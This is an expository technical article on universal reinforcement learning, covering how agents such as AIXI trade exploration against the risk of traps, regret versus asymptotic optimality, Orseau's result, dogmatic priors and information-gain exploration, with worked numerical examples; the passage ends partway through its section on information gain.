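# Exploration and survival assumptions in universal reinforcement learning agents

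## The agent, the unknown environment and the two standards of success

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with agents that learn by trial and error. An agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and must learn from experience which behaviour brings more reward. Most research in the field makes convenient assumptions about the agent's environment, for instance that the agent can see everything relevant to its next decision, or that it can get from any situation to any other. Universal reinforcement learning drops almost all of these assumptions and studies what a good agent would do if it began with hardly any knowledge of its environment and had unlimited computing power. The central model is AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000.

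An agent in an unknown environment has to try unfamiliar actions, because the best source of reward may be one it has not found yet, but some of those actions may do irreparable damage. How much the agent should explore depends on which of two standards of success researchers apply. An agent that has ruined its prospects fails by one standard but is optimal by the other.

### Actions, percepts and histories

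At each step, the agent chooses an action and the environment returns a percept, made up of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the list of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action (or a probability for each action) given the history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of the next percept, given the history and the latest action. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) assumes that there are finitely many actions and percepts and that the true environment belongs to some list of candidates, which may be infinite and may include every environment that a computer program could simulate.

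In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, for example, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) tested agents in mazes built on small grids. The agent can move in four directions or stand still, and it observes only four bits, which show which neighbouring cells are walls. The maze contains a dispenser, a cell that gives a reward with a fixed probability at every step the agent spends on it. A dispenser looks exactly like an empty cell, so the agent can find one only by standing on it until it gives a reward. In the original mazes, the dispenser's reward is 100 and moving carries a small penalty. The calculations that follow set the dispenser's reward to 1 and everything else to 0.

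The maze also shows why the definitions refer to the whole history. Two stretches of corridor produce the same four bits, so the agent has to work out its position from its record of moves rather than from the latest observation alone. Textbook reinforcement learning usually assumes a Markov decision process, in which the latest observation holds everything relevant. The history-based setting doesn't require this, and it allows much stranger environments. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) mentions one that gives a reward of 1 only if the agent outputs "prime" or "composite" and correctly describes the current step number. The agent also has a single run that never ends or restarts. By contrast, as Leike points out, an agent that loses an Atari game gets to play the same game again, so it has little reason to be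 careful.

### Value and the effective horizon

Over an endless run the total reward may be infinite, which makes policies hard to compare. The usual remedy is to discount. With geometric discounting, a reward k steps ahead counts γᵏ times as much as a reward now, for some number γ below 1. The value of a policy π in an environment μ after a history h is then

V(π, μ, h) = (1 − γ) × the expected sum of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

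where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and so on. The factor 1 − γ keeps the result between 0 and 1. Standing for ever on a dispenser that pays with probability 0.3 has a value of 0.3. The optimal value, V\*(μ, h), is the highest value that any policy can reach in μ from h onwards.

Discounting gives the agent an effective horizon, the number of steps that contain all but a small fraction ε of the future's discounted weight. Under geometric discounting, the fraction of the weight left after H steps is γᴴ, so H is ln ε / ln γ, rounded up. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this is 4.605 / 0.01005, or 458.2, which rounds up to 459 steps. With ε = 0.05, the horizon is 299 steps. Planning that far ahead takes a lot of computation. The agents of Aslanides and colleagues used a discount of 0.99 but planned only six steps ahead, which covers less than 6% of the weight.

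The horizon need not stay constant. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, also consider a discount that gives step k the weight 1/(k(k + 1)). At step t the 1% horizon is 99t, so the agent looks 9,900 steps ahead at step 100 and 99,000 steps ahead at step 1,000. They allow such discounts partly because people also tend to become less short-sighted as they grow older. Such discounts also matter mathematically, because the growth of the horizon determines whether certain kinds of optimal agent can exist.

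### The Bayes mixture and AIXI

An agent that knew the true environment would only have to plan. Chess and Go are problems of this easier kind, because exhaustive search would solve them given unlimited computing power. If the environment is unknown, the agent has to learn about it first, so it needs a way to represent many possible environments.

A Bayesian agent gives every candidate environment a weight, which expresses how strongly it believes in that candidate, and predicts with the weighted average of them all, called the Bayes mixture. After each percept, the agent multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate assigned to the percept, then divides by the probability the mixture assigned to it. Suppose a ten-by-ten maze has a single dispenser that gives a reward with probability 0.75, and the agent initially considers all 100 cells equally likely to hold it. The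 agent stands on a cell for one step and receives nothing. The candidate that places the dispenser on this cell assigned that outcome a probability of 0.25, while the other 99 assigned it 1, so the mixture assigned it 0.9925. The weight of the first candidate therefore falls from 1% to about 0.25%. After three steps on the cell without a reward, it is below 0.02%. It never reaches zero, because a working dispenser could fail to give a reward any number of times in a row.

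AIXI maximises value in a Bayes mixture over all computable environments and those whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below. The starting weight of each environment is 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, so an environment that needs ten more bits than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. To choose an action, AIXI looks ahead along every possible future, taking the best of its own actions at each point and averaging over the percepts that might follow. This calculation accounts for what the agent would learn along the way. No computer can carry it out exactly, so researchers prove theorems about AIXI and use rough approximations in experiments.

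### Staying, searching and the trap

Suppose the agent has found a dispenser that gives a reward with probability 0.3. It assigns probability p to a cell twenty steps away holding a second dispenser that gives a reward with probability 0.8. To simplify the calculation, assume the agent can tell on arrival whether the second dispenser is there.

Staying is worth 0.3. If the agent leaves and the better dispenser exists, the twenty steps without reward reduce the dispenser's value to 0.99²⁰ × 0.8, or 0.654. If the cell is empty, the agent has to walk back, and the trip is worth 0.99⁴⁰ × 0.3, or 0.201. Searching is the better choice when p exceeds about 0.22. For an agent with a discount of 0.9, staying is better even if p is 1, because the distant dispenser is worth less than 0.1.

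The agent whose p is 0.2 stays where it is. Its observations there provide no information about the far cell, so p remains at 0.2 and the agent never leaves. If the better dispenser does exist, the agent forgoes more than half of the reward it could have had. This problem is known as the conflict between exploration and exploitation. It affected a Bayesian agent of Aslanides and colleagues in a twenty-by-twenty maze, where the agent settled on a poor dispenser without discovering a better one.

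Searching more seems a good remedy as long as a wasted trip only uses up forty steps and the agent learns from it. Suppose the environment also has a cell that looks like ordinary floor but gives no reward and has no way out. This is a trap, a situation that the agent cannot leave and that permanently lowers the reward it can get. With p at 0.5, searching is worth 0.428 if the route is safe. If the agent may fall into a trap on the way out with probability q, searching is worth (1 − q) × 0.428, which is still better than staying as long as q is below 0.30. A value-maximising agent will therefore accept a risk of more than one in four of being trapped permanently for an even chance of a better dispenser.

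That may be a reasonable gamble if q is accurate, but the agent has no good way to make it accurate. It can correct a mistaken p by making the trip, but to correct a mistaken q it would have to take the step that ends its prospects. Leike compares this with people crossing a street, who rely on reflexes and upbringing to avoid some mistakes without a single training example. An agent that starts from nothing has no reflexes or upbringing to rely on.

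### Regret

The first standard of success compares the agent with the best policy from the very beginning. The regret of a policy π in an environment μ after m steps is

the largest expected total reward of any policy in μ over the first m steps − the expected total reward of π over the same steps.

The rewards in this definition are undiscounted. Regret starts at zero and almost inevitably grows, because an agent loses some reward while it learns, so its growth rate matters most. Sublinear regret means that regret divided by m, the average loss per step, tends to zero. Researchers usually take this as the sign that the agent has learned its environment.

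Suppose the best dispenser in a maze gives a reward with probability 0.8. If an agent spends 1,000 steps at the 0.3 dispenser and then moves to the best one for good, its regret levels off near 500, which averages 0.05 per step after 10,000 steps and 0.005 after 100,000. If another agent walks into the trap at step 50, it loses 0.8 at every later step, so its regret is close to 8,000 after 10,000 steps and close to 80,000 after 100,000. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that forces regret to grow linearly once the agent has reached it.

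Regret does not discount future rewards but the agent does, so an agent that maximises value can have high regret even when it knows the environment fully. Suppose one cell gives a reward of 1 per step for 500 steps and then traps the agent with no further reward, while another gives 0.9 per step for ever. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first has a value of 0.993 and the second 0.9. The fully informed agent therefore picks the first, and after step 500 its regret grows by 0.9 at every step. Leike notes more generally that the best discounting policy may have linear regret where the environment does not allow recovery.

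### Asymptotic optimality

The second standard compares the agent with the best policy from its present position. Let h be the history that the agent's own behaviour has produced by step t. The shortfall at step t is V\*(μ, h) − V(π, μ, h), where V\*(μ, h) is the best value attainable from h in the true environment μ and V(π, μ, h) is the value of continuing with the agent's policy π. A policy is asymptotically optimal if its shortfall goes to zero as t grows, for every environment μ in the class.

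Asymptotic optimality has several versions, because a random quantity can converge to zero in several senses. Lattimore and Hutter defined two. Strong asymptotic optimality requires the shortfall to tend to zero with probability 1. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average shortfall over all steps so far tend to zero with probability 1, so the agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, provided that the fraction of steps on which it makes them tends to zero. Leike adds asymptotic optimality in mean, which requires the expected shortfall to tend to zero. The strong version implies the other two, and neither of those implies the other.

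The versions can be distinguished with two buttons, one that gives a reward of 1 at every press and one that gives 0. Leike considers an agent that presses the zero-reward button at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, which is 20 times in a million steps, and the good button otherwise. This agent is weakly optimal and its regret is tiny, but it is not strongly optimal, because its shortfall is at least 1 − γ at each of those steps. Another agent starts, with probability 1/t at step t, a run of ten presses on the zero-reward button. The chance that it is in the middle of such a run tends to zero, which satisfies the condition in mean. But new runs keep starting forever, because the sum of 1/t is infinite, and the agent has a shortfall of at least 1 − γ during each one, so it is not strongly optimal either.

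Whether an agent can satisfy the strong version depends partly on whether it may act at random. Lattimore and Hutter proved that if the discount is computable, no deterministic policy satisfies it in all computable deterministic environments. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), Cohen, Catt and Hutter constructed an agent that explores at random and satisfies it in all computable probabilistic environments, provided that the agent's effective horizon is bounded.

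All versions measure the shortfall from wherever the agent now stands. In the trap cell, the best attainable value is 0 and the value of the agent's policy is also 0, so the shortfall is exactly zero. The agent that fell in at step 50 is therefore optimal in the strong sense at every later step, whatever it does. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledged this in the paper that introduced the definitions, with the example of a "hell" state, and thought it unavoidable for learning agents in environments that do not guarantee a way back. The thesis *AIXIjs* (2017) concludes that asymptotic optimality is not a particularly good measure in general environments. Leike, who compared eight notions of optimality, still found it the only one that is objective, non-trivial and attainable in general. The two judgements are compatible, because Leike's amounts to little more than a claim that the alternatives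 are worse.

The name an author uses does not always show which standard they mean. Some work on episodic learning, which divides time into separate stretches, defines "regret" so that the mistakes of earlier episodes count as given, which makes it the second standard rather than the first. Kosoy points out that a policy can enter a trap and still have sublinear regret in this sense.

### Heaven or hell

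A problem with two actions shows that no agent can achieve sublinear regret in general. Leike credits the example to a 2005 book by Hutter, and Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call it the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025).

An agent is in one of two environments, A or B, and does not know which. In A, it receives reward 1 at every step forever if its first action is "left", and 0 forever if its first action is "right". In B, these rewards are swapped. Later actions make no difference. The agent's history is empty when it makes its first choice, so it must choose "left" with the same probability p in both environments. In either environment, the best policy collects a total reward of m in the first m steps.

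| First action | Regret in A after m steps | Regret in B after m steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | m | m/2 |
| Right | m | 0 | m/2 |
| Left with probability p | (1 − p)m | pm | m/2 |

Whatever p is, the two regrets add up to m. Every policy therefore loses half of the attainable reward on average over the two environments, and its regret in at least one of them is m/2 or more, which is linear in m. Tossing a fair coin minimizes the worst-case regret, at m/2 in both environments. Discounting does not help, since the values are p in A and 1 − p in B, which average one half. A cleverer agent would do no better, because it learns with certainty from the first reward which environment it is in, but only after it can no longer use that knowledge.

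Asymptotic optimality gives the opposite result on the same problem. All policies are equally good in both environments from the second step onwards, so every policy is asymptotically optimal, including one whose first action leads to hell.

The example needs no special world, because both environments have very short programs and so belong to any class that contains all computable environments. The fatal choice may also come late. An agent that has mapped all but one cell of its maze by step 5,000 faces the same problem at that cell as it would have at step 1. As Plaut and colleagues put it, any unexplored action could lead to paradise or disaster, so the agent can neither neglect it nor risk it.

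Any positive result therefore needs either an added assumption or a weaker goal. An agent that trusts its prior does well as judged by its initial beliefs, which in the two-action problem means choosing the action that is better in the environment it thought more likely. An agent that explores until it is optimal aims only at the second standard. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that the agent can undo every mistake, which rules out the two-action problem. A more cautious agent goes only where it knows a way back, and gives up whatever it could gain elsewhere. The remaining option is to give the agent a mentor it can ask for help. Plaut and colleagues take this approach and acknowledge that their work is not immune to the two-action problem. Their agent avoids the bad action because the mentor can demonstrate a choice before the agent has to make its own, and they measure its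 regret against the mentor's performance.

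## Letting the agent's prior beliefs decide how much it explores

The first answer to the exploration problem is to rely on the agent's beliefs alone. AIXI is Bayes-optimal by definition, meaning that its policy has the highest possible value in its own Bayes mixture. It therefore explores exactly when its beliefs imply that the expected gain from an unfamiliar action exceeds the expected loss, including the risk of a trap. It has no schedule of random actions and no bonus for visiting new places.

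### How planning produces exploration

AIXI explores because its planning accounts for what it will learn later. Suppose it can press an unfamiliar button. It plans to keep pressing if the reward is high and otherwise to go back to what it did before. The value of the first press therefore includes the gains from every later decision that the result would improve. This is also why the twenty-step search for a better dispenser was worthwhile once p exceeded 0.22.

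*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report from June, says that AIXI solves the trade-off between exploration and exploitation "automatically, or rather, implicitly". At first AIXI is very uncertain about its environment, so actions that reduce the uncertainty tend to raise its expected reward in the long run. Once it is certain enough, it stops exploring. A novelty bonus, by contrast, rewards an agent for anything new, useful or not. An agent with such a bonus would watch a screen of random static for ever, whereas AIXI would ignore the static unless it helped to predict rewards.

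An agent that explores more than its beliefs justify can lose a lot of reward. In a 101-button version of an example from Leike, the first button always gives a reward of 0.999. One of the other hundred gives 1 and the rest give nothing, and the agent considers all hundred equally likely to be the good one. The Bayes-optimal agent presses the first button every time and loses a total of 0.1 over 100 steps, compared with an agent that knew the best button. An agent that keeps trying the other buttons until it finds the best one makes about 50 useless presses and loses about 50.

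### A Bayesian agent that stops exploring

Cohen and colleagues work through a case in which a Bayesian agent first explores and later gives up. The agent has two buttons. The safe one always gives a reward of ½. The other gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from that step onwards, or it gives 0 forever. The agent assigns a probability of ½ to the button giving 0 forever and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to a switch at step i, which is ¼ for step 0, 1/12 for step 1 and 1/24 for step 2. Its discount factor is 0.9.

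If the agent presses only the safe button, its value is 0.5. If it tries the other button at step 0, there is a chance of ¼ that the button already pays, in which case the agent receives 1 for ever. Otherwise it loses one reward and goes back to the safe button, which gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The try is therefore worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875,

which is more than 0.5, so the agent has to explore early in its life.

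Now suppose that it tries the button at step 100 and receives nothing. This rules out every switch up to step 100. The later switches had a combined prior probability of only 1/204, so the probability of "never" rises to 102/103. Even if every remaining switch had already happened by the time of the next try, that try would be worth no more than

102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1 ≈ 0.455.

This is less than 0.5, so the agent presses the safe button instead. This teaches it nothing about the other button, so its beliefs stay the same and it never tries that button again.

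The cut-off comes much earlier than step 100. A failed try lowers value by 0.05 and a success raises it by 0.5, so trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 1/11. After a failure at step t, the probability that the button will ever produce a reward is 1/(t + 3), so a failure at step 8 or later ends the exploration. With a discount factor of 0.99, a failed try lowers value by only 0.005, and a failure ends the exploration only from step 98 onward. A more patient agent explores for longer, but with any constant discount factor, a failure will eventually make it stop.

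If the button starts giving a reward of 1 at step 500, the agent will still receive only ½ at every remaining step. It accepted this risk knowingly, having estimated a 1 in 103 chance that the button would ever give a reward.

### Hutter's self-optimising theorem

Hutter's 2002 paper *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* gives a condition under which a Bayesian agent does learn to act optimally. Hutter calls a policy self-optimising for a class of environments if its average reward approaches the best attainable average in every environment in the class. He proved that if any self-optimising policy exists for a class, the Bayes-optimal policy is self-optimising too, with no other condition on the class.

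The proof compares the Bayes-optimal policy with a reference policy that is known to succeed. In each environment a policy has some shortfall from the best value, which is never negative. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest weighted average value of all policies, so it also has the smallest weighted average shortfall. Its shortfall in the true environment μ, multiplied by the weight w of μ, is one term of that average. Hence

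shortfall of the Bayes policy in μ ≤ (1/w) × weighted average shortfall of the reference policy.

If μ has a weight of 1/1,000 and the reference policy's average shortfall is 0.00001, the Bayesian agent falls short by at most 0.01. If the reference policy's shortfall tends to zero, the agent's does too. For discounted value, the weight w changes with the agent's experience, and Hutter shows that with probability 1 the true environment's weight does not approach zero.

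Markov decision processes satisfy the condition if they are ergodic, which in Hutter's definition means that some policy visits every state infinitely often. A reference policy for a run of m steps can act at random for about m^(2/3) steps, estimate how the environment works, and then follow the best policy for that estimate. In a run of a million steps, the random phase lasts about 10,000 steps, or 1%. With discounting, the effective horizon must grow without limit so that exploration takes up a vanishing share of it. Weighting step k by 1/k² meets this requirement, but geometric discounting does not.

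The class of all computable environments does not meet the condition, because it contains both environments of the two-action problem, and no reference policy can approach the best average in both.

A policy judged only from its present position can do better, and some agents with added exploration are asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Leike explains why the discounted version of the theorem does not extend their success to AIXI, and notes that the original wording has caused a good deal of confusion on this point. The theorem requires the reference policies to be near-optimal on the history that the Bayesian agent itself has produced. An exploring agent is near-optimal on its own history because it has explored, but if it took over from a Bayesian agent that had explored little, it would still have most of its learning to do. A Bayesian agent may not collect good data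 by itself, but the theorem does imply that it will act almost optimally if it takes over after another agent has explored enough.

### Orseau's proof that the agent can stop too early

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. In 2010, Laurent Orseau proved that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior has this property. Lattimore and Hutter call the result somewhat surprising, because researchers usually assume that Bayesian agents handle exploration in a principled way.

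Leike's version of the proof uses an environment μ with two actions. The first gives a reward of ½ at every step. The second takes the agent down a corridor that gives no reward and then leads back to the start. The corridor is longer the later the agent enters it, and always long enough to take up nearly the whole effective horizon, so an agent that enters at step t has a value of at most 1/t.

Suppose the Bayesian agent entered the corridor infinitely often. Its predictions of its own future reward become accurate over time, because it keeps observing the consequences of its own policy, so the value it expects when it enters the corridor must approach zero. But the true environment μ is deterministic, so the agent never sees evidence against it, and the weight of μ never falls below its starting value w. In μ, the agent could get a value of ½ by staying out, so the best plan in its mixture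 must be worth at least w/2. At some point the agent expects less than that from the corridor and would not enter. This contradicts the assumption, so there must be a last visit.

Staying out is correct in μ. A second environment behaves exactly like μ until after the agent's last visit, and from then on gives a reward of 1 for the action the agent has given up. The agent's experience up to that moment is the same in both environments, so it stops visiting in the second one as well. Its shortfall there is ½ at every later step, so its average shortfall tends to ½ and it fails even the weak version of asymptotic optimality. Orseau named this the "good enough effect".

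The agent cannot notice the loss, because it correctly predicts the results of its own policy and is mistaken only about an action it no longer takes. A better prior would not help, since the argument works for every prior that gives some weight to each computable environment. But the proof doesn't show that the agent reasoned badly. If the agent's probabilities were reasonable, a defender of Bayes-optimality can reply that it considered the second environment, which it happened to be in, and found it too improbable to justify another trip down the corridor.

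### Priors that paralyse AIXI

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) attributes AIXI's failure to reach optimal behaviour to bad priors, and suggests extra exploration as a remedy. Orseau's proof of this failure does not depend on a bad prior, but Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a bad prior can make the failure far worse.

AIXI's prior favours environments with short programs, but a program's length depends on the language it is written in. In theory, the language is a universal Turing machine, a machine that can run every possible program. Any such machine can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so for an agent that only predicts a sequence, the choice of machine changes the total number of mistakes by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI, whose actions affect what it sees, has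 no comparable guarantee.

Leike and Hutter's *indifference prior* applies to an agent that has two actions, 0 and 1, and whose rewards count only during its first m steps, its lifetime. They build a machine that treats the first m bits of every program as a mask. Wherever the mask has a 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the opposite one before passing it to the rest of the program. Suppose m is 2 and the agent plays 0 and then 1. The four possible masks turn this into 01, 00, 11 and 10. They turn any other pair of actions into the same four pairs, and all masks have equal weight. The agent's predictions therefore do not depend on what it does, so every policy is Bayes-optimal and the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter concede that this machine is unnatural, since it has no programs of m bits or fewer, and that their proof no longer applies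 if the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same.

The *dogmatic prior* works for an agent with an endless future and can tie it to almost any behaviour. Choose a computable policy π and a small number ε. Let ξ be an ordinary universal mixture, and let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. At the first departure from π, ν sends the agent to hell, where the reward is 0 for ever. The new prior combines the two as

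½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

This still gives every environment in the class a positive weight, so it counts as universal. After rescaling, the hell environment ν has weight 1/(1 + ε) and the ordinary mixture has weight ε/(1 + ε).

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so no observation can shift weight between them. If the agent departs from π, it expects a reward of 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, for an overall expectation of at most ε/(1 + ε). The agent therefore follows π as long as it expects more than ε from doing so.

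If ε = 0.01 and π is the policy of standing on a dispenser that pays with probability 0.3, staying is worth 0.3 and any other action is worth at most 0.0099. The agent would stay even if the ordinary part of its mixture were certain that the neighbouring cell paid 1 at every step. If the task is instead to predict bits and π gets every third one right, the agent scores ⅓, less than it would get by tossing a coin.

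The agent abandons π only when it expects very little reward from following it. In a 2015 discussion on the internet forum LessWrong, *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid*, one participant imagines an AIXI whose dogma is to print "I am stupid". Its operators could try to cure it by withholding reward, which would eventually push its expectations below ε. But if ε is small enough, an occasional accidental reward would keep it printing.

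The prior also needs little distortion. Leike and Hutter calculate that an ordinary program needs only −log₂ ε extra bits, rounded up, to run on the dogmatic machine. This is 7 bits for ε = 0.01 and 20 for one in a million. In the other direction, the number of extra bits depends mainly on the length of the program for π, which is short for a policy such as "do nothing". A rule that accepts only machines with short translation programs would therefore not easily exclude simple dogmas. It would also need a reference machine to measure against, which someone would again have to choose. Leike and Hutter mention that Markus Müller tried to single out natural machines by how easily they simulate one another, but failed because the distribution he was looking for does not exist.

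### Why Pareto optimality does not help

AIXI still maximises expected reward under its own prior. Genewein and colleagues note that other agents may do better in particular environments, but none does better on average under the universal prior. The Legg–Hutter intelligence score uses the same average to rate a policy across all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. The dogmatic prior shows how much this average depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI with one universal prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the environments are weighted by another. They also prove that any computable policy, including "do nothing", scores almost as high as the best policy under some universal prior.

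Pareto optimality looks like a way around this, because its definition does not involve a prior. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Hutter proved that Bayes-optimal policies are always Pareto optimal. A policy that did at least as well everywhere and better somewhere would have a higher weighted average value, but the Bayes-optimal policy already has the highest.

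In the class of all computable environments, however, every policy is Pareto optimal. Leike and Hutter prove this using "buddy environments". Take any policy π and a rival that beats it in some environment. The two must choose different actions after some history. The buddy environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent chooses as π does and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse there, so it does not Pareto dominate π. The buddy environment is always computable, even if π is not, because its program has to store only one finite history and one action.

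An agent that stands in a corner of a maze and never moves is thus Pareto optimal, because in some computable environment the first step out of the corner leads to hell. An agent that walks into every trap it can find is also Pareto optimal. Since every policy has this property, including AIXI, it can't be used to tell good exploration from bad.

### When refusing an experiment is rational

An agent may be right to refuse to explore. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent exploring enough to be asymptotically optimal will end up destroyed or incapacitated in environments that meet their assumptions, and they write that AIXI's decision to stop exploring "seems like reasonable behavior". One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing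 out on something enormous. An asymptotically optimal agent would eventually have had to jump to find out.

The participants in *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid* disagreed over whether an agent should explore at some minimum rate regardless of its prior. One objected by describing two physical theories that fit all observations so far. An experiment could decide between them, but it would destroy the universe if the first theory were true. The participant argued that whether to run the experiment must depend on how probable the first theory is, and an agent that explores at a fixed rate doesn't take that probability into account. The same participant pointed out that a bad prior can also make AIXI explore too much.

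This is a good argument against a fixed rate, but the alternative makes everything depend on the prior. In the maze with a possible trap, an agent that starts with q, the probability of falling in, at 0.4 values the search at 0.257 and staying at 0.3, so it stays. That is sensible if the route really is that dangerous, but if the route is safe, the agent gives up nearly a third of the value it could have had and can never discover this from what it sees at its dispenser. The dogmatic agent makes the same kind of calculation with q at 0.99. Its reasoning is no worse than the cautious agent's, since the two differ only in where their values of q came from.

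The objector therefore wanted a better prior, because being universal is not enough. Several participants suspected that a programming language would produce a dogmatic agent only if it were designed to, but none of them had a proof. Genewein and colleagues also grant that the choice of machine may matter in practice. They suggest training an approximate universal agent on as much data from interesting sources as possible. Such data could include the results of risks others have already taken, which the agent could never safely collect itself.

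Another participant proposed a learning phase in which an operator overrides the agent's controls and makes it try a range of actions, so that it can learn that they do not lead to hell. This would correct a dogma about printing "I am stupid", but not a prior with a large weight on a world exactly like ours except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the sun. No operator would force the agent to test that belief, so the agent would still hold it after training.

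Leike and Hutter trace the problem to discounting. An agent that discounts the future has to start exploiting early, when it knows little and relies most on its prior, and it then never gathers the evidence that would correct the prior. They recommend adding exploration, but warn that an agent that explores enough must sometimes take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

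## Adding exploration until the agent becomes optimal

The second answer to the exploration problem is to build extra exploration into the agent, so that its success no longer depends on its prior. The goal is an agent guaranteed to learn any computable environment well enough to act optimally from whatever situation it has reached by then. Orseau proved that AIXI is not such an agent. Since 2011, researchers have worked out which forms of this guarantee are attainable and what kind of exploration they require.

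### Which guarantees are possible

Lattimore and Hutter constructed an agent for deterministic environments. It has a list of all computable deterministic environments and acts as if the first one that fits its history were the true one. At each step t, it also has a 1/t probability of starting a burst of about log t random actions. This adds up to roughly 95 random actions in the first million steps. The agent is weakly asymptotically optimal under geometric discounting.

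The proof is by contradiction. The agent drops an environment once its predictions fail, and the true environment's predictions never fail, so the agent eventually settles on one environment. Suppose it settles on a wrong one, and its plans are seriously suboptimal on a share of steps that does not shrink to zero. Infinitely many exploration bursts then begin at such steps. If a burst followed the optimal plan for one effective horizon, the agent would see something that its chosen environment had not predicted. With two actions and a horizon of h steps, the probability of this is about 2⁻ʰ. This probability is the same for every burst, so it eventually happens, and the agent drops the environment it had supposedly settled on. For a discount factor of 0.99 and a horizon of 459 steps, the probability is about 10⁻¹³⁸, and the bursts do not last 459 steps until around step 10¹⁹⁹.

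A more patient agent may not achieve even this. Take the discount that gives step k the weight 1/(k(k + 1)), under which half of the future's weight at step t lies in the next t steps. Suppose the action "up" always gives a reward of ½ and "down" gives ¼. An agent that keeps making runs of "down" from some step t to step 2t permanently lowers its average value, so a weakly optimal agent must eventually stop making them. But in another environment, one such run after that point unlocks a reward of 1 for every further "down". The agent never discovers this, and its value is at least 1/8 below optimal from then on. Under geometric discounting, such a test takes the same number of steps whenever it starts. Here a test that starts at step t takes another t steps, so an agent that repeats it forever can't be weakly optimal in the first environment.

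A similar pair of environments shows that no deterministic policy can satisfy the strong version when the discount is computable. In the first environment, "up" gives ½ and "down" gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the next 29 steps carry a quarter of the total weight given to future rewards. A strongly optimal agent must therefore reach some step T after which it never again chooses "down" 29 times in a row. The second environment is identical, except that after 29 consecutive "downs" following step T, every further "down" gives a reward of 1. The agent never sees this difference, so it behaves the same way in both environments, and its shortfall in the second stays at least ¼ forever.

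This argument needs a fixed step T, which a random policy may not have. Such a policy can explore infinitely often even as its probability of exploring falls to zero. But the agent cannot commit to long bursts of exploration, because each burst would cause a new shortfall. It has to decide at every step whether to keep exploring, so long runs soon become very rare. If the agent explores with probability 1/t at step t, the chance that a run of 29 exploratory choices starts at any given step from 1,000 onwards is below 10⁻⁸⁷.

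Lattimore and Hutter also proved that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal in all computable environments. An environment can run a copy of the agent's program, predict its next action and reward only a different action. The agent then receives 0 at every step, although a reward of 1 was always available. Lattimore and Hutter did not consider this a serious problem in practice, because the hostile environment has to be about as complex as the agent and tailored to it. They were more concerned about environments that are themselves learning agents, since the agent and the environment could then try to outdo each other in complexity without limit.

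### Why a falling rate of random actions is not enough

The simplest way to explore is to take a random action occasionally, which is called ε-greedy exploration. This is enough for asymptotic optimality in ordinary Markov decision processes, but a general environment may never return to the same state. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a chatbot, whose conversation with a person never does.

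If the rate of random actions falls as 1/t, the agent may never learn about something it can see only at exponentially growing intervals. Suppose a door opens only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and going through it permanently raises the agent's reward from ½ to 1. The agent tries the door at step 2ⁿ with probability at most 2⁻ⁿ. If it misses the first ten openings, the probabilities for all the remaining ones add up to less than 1 in 1,000, so it will almost certainly never go through, and it will fall nearly ½ short of optimal at each opening.

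A slower decline doesn't solve the problem. With a rate of 1/log t, the agent would eventually try this door, but it could still miss one that opens at steps 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, each the square of the last. However slowly the rate falls to zero, some environment offers opportunities so rarely that the agent could miss them all. Agents that avoid this problem explore according to how much they still have to learn rather than the number of steps taken.

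### Information gain

Researchers measure what an agent still has to learn by the entropy of its beliefs. Each candidate environment with weight w contributes w × log₂(1/w) bits. The entropy is 6.64 bits when the agent considers 100 cells equally likely to hold the only dispenser, and zero when it is certain of its environment. The information gain from a percept is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it.

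A single percept can have a negative information gain. If an agent gives two candidates weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and a surprising percept makes them equally likely, its entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1. The expected gain, however, is never negative. *AIXIjs* derives a formula for it:

expected information gain = the sum, over all candidates ν, of w(ν) × KL(ν ‖ ξ)

Here w(ν) is the current weight of ν, and ξ is the Bayes mixture. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much ν's predictions differ from the mixture's. It is the average of log₂(ν(e)/ξ(e)) over the percepts e, weighted by their probabilities under ν.

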